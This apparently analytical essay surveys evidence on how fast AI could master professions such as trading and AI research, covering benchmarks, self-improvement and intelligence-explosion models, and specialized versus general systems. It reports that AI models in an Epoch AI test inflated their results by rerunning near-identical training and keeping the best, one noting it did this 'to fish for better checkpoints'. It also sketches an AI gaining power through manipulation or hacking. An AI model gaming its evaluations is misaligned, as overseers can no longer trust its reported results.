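Researchers have tested some recent models on past prices hidden from the models. In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nine models wrote programs to choose among 3,042 Chinese shares. They could try up to five versions on prices from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers then ran the final program on 2024 prices. Testing each model at several levels of reasoning effort gave 38 runs. Thirteen made money, and one, by GPT-6 Sol, beat the market's 17.1% return by 1.4 percentage points.

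GPT-6 Astra got the highest overall score, mainly by staying out of the market. After its first versions lost money, it added a rule to buy only when the typical share had risen over both the past week and the past month. This kept it in cash while the market fell about 30% in early 2024, but it also missed most of the recovery and finished the year with a 10.7% return. Most of these 2026 models lost money even though their training data probably covered 2024.

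Wang separated skill from market gains more carefully, though with smaller models than Astra. Six models traded 56 large American companies through the crash of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant edge. In the median run, 78% of the return came from holding the market or well-known types of share, such as recent winners. Compared with random picks from the same industry on the same day, the average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, and a trader with no skill would average the 50th. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random choices ended 5.2 points apart on average.

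The models were better at following rules than at finding them. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, it reduced its holdings in every comparison.

The most favorable evidence comes from *AutoAlphaBench* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Nine models wrote formulas for ranking Chinese shares, usually with up to five backtests per formula. In one setting the models chose all their own ideas, and in another the researchers assigned research directions, such as volatility. The table gives average Sharpe ratios during development and on held-out prices.

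| Model and setting | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, own ideas | 2.22 | −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, assigned directions | 2.73 | 1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, own ideas | 2.29 | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra, assigned directions | 2.43 | 1.66 |
| Step 5 Preview, own ideas | 2.98 | 1.84 |

The held-out figure was lower in all 26 sets of results that had both numbers. When Opus 5.5 came up with its own ideas, three-quarters of its proposals concerned how easily shares trade. Yet it had ranked first among the nine when the researchers supplied the hypotheses, so good execution evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment about what to investigate.

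The held-out results with assigned directions are still well above zero, and 35 of the 36 portfolios that Deng and colleagues built from the formulas beat a Chinese share index between January 2023 and September 2026. This is weaker evidence than 35 independent successes would be, because the portfolios all covered the same market and years. The researchers also don't say how much of the gain came from well-known investing styles, which explained most of the returns in Wang's study, and the models may have memorized data from part of the period. Most of the researchers work at StepFun, which makes Step 5 Preview, the top model in the free-choice setting.

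Other researchers report high Sharpe ratios too. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) gives 1.87 over 91 trading days that its models had not seen, a *t* of only about 1.1. *AQuA* (2026) gives 2.15 over 2021 to 2025, a *t* of almost 5, which is too high to explain by chance in a single test. But the trades were simulated with very low assumed costs, and keeping the test period hidden depended on the people running the system choosing not to look at it.

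### A strategy that passed every test but the last

In *Hard to Fool* (2026), Henry Zhang, who has built trading systems for fifteen years, describes a research program he designed to make false discoveries difficult. A language model proposes trading rules in a fixed format, and ordinary code that the model can't change decides whether they pass. Each rule must succeed in a discovery period and then in a validation period. After that, the system can open the final held-out period once, and it records this before reading any of that period's data.

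In one campaign, the model's thirteenth run produced a rule for trading options on QQQ, a fund that follows large technology companies. The rule was to sell a kind of insurance on Mondays and Tuesdays, if the price was high enough, against a fall in the fund by the end of the day.

| | Discovery | Validation | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Profit per trade, % of the spread's width | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |
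| Number of trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

The rule still made a little money in the final test but lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it. It had looked excellent twice by the end of validation, so someone who stopped there would have put money into it.

The final test lasted only six months, so by the formula above, the standard error of its Sharpe ratio is about 1.4. A worthless rule might produce a result of 0.26, but a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 would do that badly about one time in nine. Zhang was right not to trade on the rule, though the test doesn't prove that it was worthless. A learner in this market can use two and a half years of data on one idea and still not know whether it works.

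Two results survived from about two dozen campaigns. First, shares with an unusually large proportion of their trading away from public exchanges tend to do worse over the next 1, 5 and 20 days. This pattern held in every year from 2021 to 2026, with absolute *t*-statistics between 3.1 and 5.8. Second, the shares that fall most on days when the whole market crashes tend to recover afterwards. Zhang set out to test the opposite idea, that unusual price jumps continue, and rejected it. Zhang presents both results as research findings, not as strategies ready to trade.

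The system's usual proposer is a small model with 7 billion weights, so a stronger one might suggest better ideas. But with more ideas, more would do well by luck. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026), the best of an agent's 102 attempts had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 during the search and 0.18 on held-out data. That attempt gained 4.7% over four years, while holding the market gained 40.8%.

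### Whether the public trials miss the real successes

Moran considers most of the public contests too short and noisy to support firm conclusions, and this view is statistically sound. Two weeks of losses reveal almost as little about a model as two weeks of gains. Losses across thousands of accounts are stronger evidence, although many of those accounts used the same model and traded the same assets at the same time.

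Moran also points out that the contestants lacked a professional firm's private research and efficient execution. He expects the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* (2026), Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management describes the resources such a firm has. Jupiter has collected live data for 20 years, so it knows exactly what information it had on any past day. It also has a record of what its own trades cost, which no newcomer can buy.

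Even with such data, an AI might produce weak ideas. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek that the text models learn from contains a huge amount of bad trading research and little or no good research. Izydorczyk writes that traders leave many practical techniques unpublished, so coding agents often can't find the instructions they need. Traders have no public library of working strategies comparable to the millions of working programs that programmers can study online. If Taylor is right, an AI would have to rediscover much of the profession's knowledge or learn it while working at a firm that has it.

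According to the Bloomberg report on ThinkAdvisor, Izydorczyk also expects outsiders whose AI does make money to keep quiet about it for a while, because successful trading pays better than gaining a few more social media followers. Publishing a method can also cost its owner money, as McLean and Pontiff's figures show. So the lack of public successes is only weak evidence that AI can't trade, since few successes would be public even if it could, but it isn't evidence of hidden profits either. The trials do support the narrower conclusion that giving a general model of 2025 or early 2026 an account and ordinary market data was not enough.

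### The Medallion fund

The Medallion fund shows that a lasting edge can exist. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has run it since 1988. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts the fund's average return through 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after. Luck can't plausibly explain this, because even a Sharpe ratio of 2 would give a *t*-statistic of about 11 over 31 years.

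Medallion makes very many small, short-term trades. Robert Mercer, one of its leaders, reportedly said that it was right 50.75% of the time. If gains and losses are equal in size, a trader with that record needs about 18,000 independent bets to reach a *t*-statistic of 2. Someone who traded once a day would need about 70 years to make that many bets, but Medallion could make them quickly.

The fund also shows that its strategies work only with a limited amount of money. Renaissance has kept it to roughly $10 billion by paying out the profits, and it bought out the last outside investors in 2005. Reinvested at 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to $1.6 trillion in ten years. Renaissance's larger funds for outsiders have done far worse. In 2020 one lost about a fifth of its value, while Medallion reportedly gained 76%.

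Renaissance hired mathematicians and scientists instead of financiers, so its history is also evidence of how fast capable newcomers can learn to trade. Simons left mathematics for trading in 1978, and Medallion became consistently profitable in 1990, after losing money the year before. Mercer and Peter Brown came from speech recognition at IBM in 1993. By Zuckerman's account, they needed about two years to make the firm's share trading work, with its data and colleagues to help them. An AI could write the same programs much faster today, but its rivals would have decades of records and AI of their own.

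How long an AI would need to learn to trade well would therefore depend heavily on where it started. At a firm that already makes thousands of cheap trades a day, it could find out within weeks or months whether its ideas improved the firm's results. With an ordinary brokerage account it might need years, and its owner would probably make money sooner by hiring it out as a programmer.

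## Whether the AI must improve itself first

If an AI has to improve itself first, it would master AI research, use that skill to become much better at learning, and only then move on to other professions. It might quickly become expert in several of them.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers", or abilities in which an AI might far surpass people: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI that excelled at intelligence amplification, which includes AI research, could keep raising its own intelligence until it had the other five as well. Excelling at one of the others doesn't lead to the rest so easily, since designing excellent batteries doesn't make an AI better at persuading people.

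But an AI could also start with an ability other than self-improvement and use it to acquire the rest. If it earned enough money, it could rent computers and hire people to improve it. If it were extremely persuasive, it could get AI researchers to do this for free. It could also get money or computing power by hacking or selling inventions. Bostrom accepted part of this reply, writing that an AI that excelled only at strategy might get human researchers to make it more intelligent.

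This reply shows that an AI with one superpower could get the others, but not how it would get the first. One way is for companies to train it as usual, with people in charge, which is how models surpassed the best mathematicians in 2026. So an AI doesn't have to redesign itself to become expert in a field where a machine can check every answer.

But "the usual way" already includes a lot of help from AI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, and that Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of method and that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help. The mathematical results therefore show that *full* self-improvement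 is unnecessary, but not how long the same progress would have taken without AI assistance.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Another dispute is about who would get the new abilities. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

Yudkowsky thought that one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps in days or weeks, because an AI that improved its own design would use the better design to find the next improvement. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom causes slightly less than one further split on average, but grows explosively if it causes slightly more. He thought a small team with the right ideas might set off such a process.

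Hanson expected the gains to spread across the economy. He thought a capable mind depends on a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, and that no single project could produce most of them. Firms would trade these pieces, as they trade tools and parts. He also pointed out that farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, but neither allowed one small group to outgrow everyone else combined.

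Events since then support parts of both views. As Hanson expected, no project has kept a long lead. OpenAI was the first to reach nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in September 2026, and models from Google and Anthropic were close behind by November. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a small team could afford. But Yudkowsky was right that a few general methods would matter more than a large market in separate skills, since one trained model can now write software, prove theorems and search for enzymes. His main prediction remains untested, because it concerns an AI that can do AI research without people.

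The dispute matters particularly for trading, where an AI has to outdo its rivals. If Hanson is right, many firms would get similar systems at about the same time, and competition between them would eliminate the profits. If Yudkowsky is right, one owner might have a much better trader than anyone else, though its profits would still be limited because its own orders would move prices.

### Copies that merge what they learn

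Ilya Sutskever pictured a superintelligence as a mind that can learn any job. Patel, interviewing him for *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, argued that such a mind wouldn't need to improve its own design. Its owner could put copies to work throughout the economy. Each would learn a different job, as a new employee does, and the copies would then combine what they had learned. The resulting model could do every job, which no person can, because people can't merge their minds.

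Sutskever agreed that this could cause very rapid economic growth, but said its speed was hard to predict. The workers would be efficient, but the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds.

Merging would be simplest if the copies kept their knowledge in files, since their owner could put all the files in one collection. The merged system would then have to find the right file among files from every profession, and agents can get worse at this as an unsorted collection grows. The merged system would also lack any skill that a copy had learned by changing its weights.

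Changes to weights are harder to combine. Suppose every copy starts with the same weights *w*, and copy *i* ends with *w*ᵢ after learning its job. A developer can try to merge them by adding up the changes:

merged weights = *w* + *λ* × the sum over all copies of (*w*ᵢ − *w*)

Here *λ* scales the summed changes. If the copy that learned law raised a weight by 0.2 and the copy that learned nursing lowered it by 0.2, the changes cancel, and the merged model may do both jobs worse. Setting *λ* to one divided by the number of copies averages the changes, so with 100 copies, a change that only one copy made shrinks to a hundredth of its size. A larger *λ* preserves more of each skill but also lets the copies' unwanted side effects add up.

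Averaging works much better when the copies learn similar things and merge often. Google has used it for phone keyboards, where each phone trains a small model on its owner's typing and sends back only the changes. The phones all learn the same task, whereas Patel's copies would spend months learning different ones.

The most dependable way to merge what the copies have learned is to train one model on all their experience together, since mixing subjects largely prevents catastrophic forgetting. This requires detailed records of what each copy did and how well it worked. Merging is also a new round of training, which takes time and money and needs its own tests.

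Customers might not allow it either. Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that companies selling AI to businesses now promise never to train on their customers' data. A bank whose lending methods gave it an advantage wouldn't want an AI to teach them to other banks. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay the bank more than the bank's future profits, perhaps in shares, or train a model for that bank alone. The second arrangement is easier to agree on, but it rules out the merging that Patel's argument depends on.

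Patel's route is technically plausible in the form of regular retraining, which Cursor already does with its users' sessions. But the copies can't yet learn a job as efficiently as a good employee. Someone has to invent a way to do that first, though it could be a person rather than the AI. The merged model would be superhuman mainly in breadth. It wouldn't necessarily be better at biology than the best biologist, unless what it had learned in other jobs helped.

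An AI that only has to master one profession can pool the experience of many copies doing that job, which is easier than merging what copies learn in different jobs.

### Four paths beyond human level

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths AI could take from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large organizations of people. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, say the paths could run in parallel and speed one another up.

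- Developers could keep *scaling*, with more computing power, larger models and more data.
- Researchers could find a *new paradigm*, such as a different kind of network or training.
- Many human-level agents could form *groups* that achieve more than their members could separately, as companies do.
- AI could improve AI, in what they call *recursive self-improvement*.

Genewein and colleagues define the last path broadly. It includes AI systems that write papers, tools or notes that later systems use, and groups of agents that free up resources by specializing. Much of this wouldn't count under the narrower definition, which requires an AI to do AI research. AlphaZero, for example, did no AI research. Its network suggested chess moves, a search program looked ahead and found better ones, and the network then learned to imitate the search. After many rounds it was superhuman, using a method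 its designers had fixed in advance.

None of the first three paths requires AI to do the research, even though they lead to abilities far beyond expert skill in one profession. Scaling alone might bring large gains. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on computation grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make each computation go three times as far. Together these multiply *effective compute* by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. They cautiously estimate that the cost of running today's AI falls fourfold a year, so work that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

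They also list obstacles that could slow these paths. The most important one for professional skill is what they call the evaluation problem. AlphaZero could improve without people because the rules of chess determine who has won. An AI that is better than its teachers at medicine or management needs another reliable way to tell good work from bad, or its improvement may stall.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

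The fourth path is the only one in which progress might accelerate by itself. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. But research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and call the amount of research that each computer can do its *efficiency*. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Then

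time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the last. The AI works only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long, and progress slows down. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last. An AI that works twice as fast finishes it in 29% less time, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is *r* = 1, much like the threshold in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

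*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates *r* from recent trends. Each year, AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient, and the number of researchers at leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The table applies the formula to these values, assuming that the first doubling takes one year.

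| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 years | 2,048 years | about 3,600 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 8 months | 8.2 years |
| 2.52 | 8 months | 8 days | 2.9 years |

Ten doublings would make AI about a thousand times as efficient. The evidence is compatible with that happening in three years or effectively never. Tadepalli's central estimate implies acceleration so slight that the first decade would hardly differ from steady growth.

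AI can't yet do all the research, so Tadepalli adds a second condition, that it must take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Any tasks that people still have to do eventually hold up everything else, just as waiting for experiments limits the gain from faster thinking in biology. AI must also keep becoming more efficient, because the same computers have to handle more tasks as it takes them over.

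To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people were needed for 20% of the work, one doubling would cut that to 8% and another to about 3%. The second condition requires a return above 1, and this estimate gives 3.45.

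Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values. In 49% of them, both conditions held and produced what economists call a software intelligence explosion, meaning a lasting acceleration with no additional computers or human researchers. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter of the two limits in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result. Better measurements of how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other measurements together.

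The estimate for tasks is probably too favorable, because METR mostly tests well-specified tasks. Research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, and an AI that can do a week of well-specified work may still be unable to make that decision in an afternoon. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

That omission could matter, according to Forethought, because some new algorithms help only when developers also train larger models on more data, which they couldn't do in an explosion with a fixed number of computers. If this made algorithmic progress half as fast, it would halve *r*. Tadepalli's central estimate would drop to about 0.54, and there would be no explosion.

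### Whether data would stop the loop

Forethought mainly addresses a different objection, that AI would run out of data. Its answer is also a modern version of Bostrom's argument for doing AI research first. Current methods might need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. But an AI that had become superhuman at AI research could work inside a data center to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. It could then learn medicine or accounting.

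Whether the AI must improve itself first depends on whether a learning method developed on computer tasks would work elsewhere. Forethought points out that learning methods have transferred well even though trained networks have not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a network to play either game. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was built for text and also works for images and sound. Similarly, people can learn physics even though their brains evolved for a very different life.

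Once the AI had such a method, it would need relatively few examples of each job. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people in an occupation could record about 300 years of experience in four months, using screen recordings and wearable cameras. It guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

This is more convincing for accounting than for science or trading. Laboratory cameras can record what biologists already do, but they can't show what an unknown enzyme does. In trading, a better learner would get more out of the same prices, but two weeks of results would still be too few to separate skill from luck. Self-improvement could greatly reduce the practice an AI needs, but the AI would still have to wait for new facts.

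Forethought expects data to slow the intelligence explosion itself. Much of the progress in data quality has come from filtering out poor text and paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one.

The other problem is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs people have written. If an AI invented a replacement, it would have only its own description to learn from. It might then be worse at using the new method than the old one until it had written enough practice material or learned to need less.

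Forethought argues that data problems would lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so each step would still be shorter than the one before. Steps that would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months might take 18, 12 and 7.5. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

The argument is sound if the costs stay proportional, but on Tadepalli's estimate even a small departure from that could make it fail. At an *r* of 1.07, each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the last. If data problems lengthened the doublings by a further 5% with each step, progress would no longer accelerate.

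### Experiments on AI doing AI research

The models assume that AI can do research, and several groups tested this in 2026. The most favorable results come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information, in small open models. Each kind already had a public benchmark.

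Five agents worked on each problem at the same time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a program to implement it. The program had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code. The score was a geometric mean across several benchmarks, so a method got zero if there was any benchmark it did not improve.

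Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people received $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage. People submitted their ideas without ever seeing a score, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct. But the improvements also appeared on a held-out benchmark and on larger models, so luck alone doesn't explain them.

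In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 improved the behavior of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioral test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. This comes close to an AI training its successor, although the training improved the successor's behavior, not its capabilities.

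Other experiments with a clear measure of success also went well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them one of two AI models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot on one task.

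*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new training method, with 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet connection. Epoch compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither AI had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Sol seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

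Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, much as a trader might test worthless rules until one shows a profit. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training and still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

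The clearest failures were in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' versions on a conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave them a 2 and a 1, and rejected both.

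The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But they lacked judgment. They began with sensible ideas but dropped them after weak tests on small, artificial datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automatic reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the experiments. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

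Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the papers.

### Why the results differ

Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. both used Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed, but the tasks were very different.

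| Task | Feedback | Human work for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a known fault | A score after about 30 minutes of training | One idea, up to eight hours | Agents did better on all seven problems |
| Invent a training method | A noisy score after expensive training | A successful published method | Sol got 15% of the human method's gain, Fable 5 none |
| Answer an open question | Criticism, but no score to raise | Months of research | Rejected twice |

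An agent that gets quick, reliable scores can make up for poor judgment by trying many methods. When it can make only a few attempts, it has to choose them well. When there is no score, it also has to decide what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach. The same pattern appeared in software engineering, where models do better on machine-graded tests than on work that a maintainer has to accept.

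Epoch also set a harder human standard than Chen and colleagues did. It chose a method that had already succeeded, while they used untested ideas. Most human researchers would probably also fail to match that method with the same computing budget, though nobody tested this. The 15% therefore doesn't mean that the model is 15% as good as a typical researcher.

These failures don't prove that AI can't have new ideas. Models have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century, using proof checkers to confirm when a proof was correct. None of the earlier experiments tested the unreleased models that produced those proofs.

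How much this matters for the feedback loop depends on what kind of research drives AI progress. According to Genewein and colleagues, most gains in efficiency have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. Agents are already good at finding small changes when they can measure the effect. But they still use a lot of computing power, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

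A learning method that needs as few examples as a person does would probably be a larger change. The company Prime Intellect had AI agents compete to train a small language model in fewer steps. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but every winning method resembled something already in the literature. AI could therefore speed up the steady improvement of present systems well before it can invent the kind of learner that Forethought expects to master every other profession.

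## Whether one general system is needed or specialized ones will do

Nobody has yet built a learner that masters any profession from a few examples, so companies still have to choose between improving one general model and building a separate system for each field. The better choice depends on what expertise is. On one view, it is mostly general ability plus a little knowledge specific to the field, so an AI that had become a good engineer could become a good lawyer within weeks or months, then master other fields. On the other view, experts rely on a huge amount of knowledge that is mostly useless in other fields, so AI will have to learn each profession separately.

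### Four skills or thousands

Oliver Habryka comes close to the first view in *There are only four skills*. Habryka runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong. Lightcone's staff may write software one week and repair a toilet the next. After watching them learn, Habryka concluded that intelligence explains most of the difference in how well people do a job, with conscientiousness second. Someone with four years of experience in an industry seemed about as good as an equally able person with twenty.

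Habryka sorts everything else into four groups of skills: technical, design, management and physical. Someone who is good at one task in a group can become expert at any other task in it within six months. For example, Habryka classes both interface design and legal argument as design, and thinks a very smart interface designer could match a company's lawyers after three months. Moving to a different group takes longer, and an engineer who has never managed anyone may need a year or more to become good at management.

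Habryka presents the theory half in jest, and the evidence comes mostly from one organization, Lightcone. Several experienced people objected in the comments. A mechanical engineer wrote that a bright newcomer can complete a simple project, but experts solve problems a newcomer wouldn't know existed. The founder of a failed sensor company said that asking one question at the start, about what the market required, would have saved two years, a few million dollars and the company. Another reader suspected that Lightcone had learned which tasks its generalists could pick up in six months and had stopped giving them others.

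Chess is a difficult case for the theory because it offers perfect feedback and unlimited practice, yet almost nobody who took it up after age 20 has become a grandmaster. Habryka conceded that research mathematics is also among the hardest fields to enter, but replied that employers rarely need an expert's full range. A company that hires a lawyer usually needs only one or two legal specialties.

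Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "expert" means. After six months, a newcomer might handle the ordinary cases well but still miss the rare one that ruins the company. Unwritten warnings like the sensor founder's are harder for an AI to learn than chess, which AlphaZero mastered within hours.

Habryka's grouping of skills fits the unevenness of present AI fairly well. In this grouping, programming is a technical skill but planning the structure of a large program is a design skill, and Habryka would expect a quantitative trader to need many months to learn to write code that colleagues can maintain. AI models are likewise better at writing code that passes tests than code that satisfies a maintainer. Feedback could explain this pattern equally well, since a machine can score most technical work but little design work.

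David Hugh-Jones takes the second view in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), on the blog Wyclif's Dust. Hugh-Jones argues that models became good at many things at once because text from the internet covers every subject. Further progress depends on reinforcement learning, which needs practice tasks from each job, and practice at plumbing has little in common with practice at actuarial work. Much of what professionals know is also *tacit knowledge*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people can do but can't fully put into words. Hugh-Jones doubts that a lawyer's tacit knowledge would help a doctor, or even that a trader's would carry over from one hedge fund to another. Even an AI that reasoned better than any person would therefore face a "slow grind" through separate occupations.

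AI has improved quickly at mathematics and programming since then. But developers built practice tasks for both, so this doesn't show that learning one helped with the other.

### Transfer between distant skills in people

Hugh-Jones says that people don't easily transfer skills between fields, but cites no study. Psychologists have studied the question for more than a century and mostly agree with the claim. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles and found that the training improved their judgment of other shapes much less. They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two tasks share elements.

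The student who learned to remember 79 digits was a keen runner and memorized groups of digits as race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six. Similarly, in a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, a chess master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could put far more of the pieces back from memory than a beginner could, but had no such advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

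Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined many studies of whether chess, music or memory training improves other abilities. The benefits shrank to about zero when the comparison group also did something new and engaging. Long schooling is an exception, as a 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each additional year of education raises intelligence scores by about one to five points.

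People can also fail to use knowledge they already have. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. They then asked the students how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays when a ray strong enough to kill it would also kill healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. In one version of the experiment, about a fifth of the students found the answer without a hint, but about nine in ten did when told the story might help. A harness could give an AI that kind of hint on every problem with little extra computation.

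General ability matters even if learning one subject doesn't help with the next, because able people learn most subjects faster. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues corrected the data differently and got 0.31, compared with 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. Squaring the correlations for ability shows that it explains 26% of the variation in performance on the older estimate and 10% on the newer one. Neither figure supports Habryka's view that ability explains most of the difference.

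Hunter had also found that ability improves performance mainly because more able workers learn more about the job. If so, both views are partly right, since general ability is useful largely for acquiring job-specific knowledge. An AI with more general ability would learn each job faster but would still have to learn each one.

### Many services instead of one agent

Several specialized systems could together provide wide competence without any one of them having all of it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of *comprehensive AI services*. A service, as LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines it, does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time, whereas a general agent pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. For example, one service might translate contracts and another might read X-rays.

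Some of the services would develop new services. If a hospital needed a system to schedule operations, these services would collect the data, then train, test and deliver a model. Together, the services could then take on any task, though no single one could. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. Some of the products would be agents, but the system wouldn't need an agent that could do everything.

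Richard Ngo states the main objection in *Comments on CAIS*, which is that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent, while more powerful ones are harder to make sure are safe. Suppose a company wants to sell a medical device abroad and uses separate services for translation, law and pricing. Even if the translation is accurate and the legal advice is correct, the translated brochure may make a promise that local law forbids. Someone has to notice that the brochure needs to be checked against the legal advice. A coordinator that could reliably notice such problems in any business would be close to a general agent.

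Ngo accepts that narrow systems could still replace many professionals. For example, a system trained on court documents might learn to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding the law as people do.

The more training carries over between professions, the less total training a general system needs. Suppose each of ten professions takes a year of training, and 80% of that training is the same for all of them. Ten separate systems would need ten years of training, while one general system would need 0.8 + 10 × 0.2, or 2.8 years. If only 20% were shared, the general system would need 8.2 years. A developer with enough computers could train the ten separate systems at the same time and finish in one year, so specialization could be just as fast, but at a higher cost. If an eleventh profession that nobody had planned for were added later, the general system would learn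 it in about ten weeks at 80% shared training, while a new specialized system would need the full year.

Companies often combine the two approaches by giving one general model different instructions and tools for each job, so services that look separate may run on the same model.

### Programming contests

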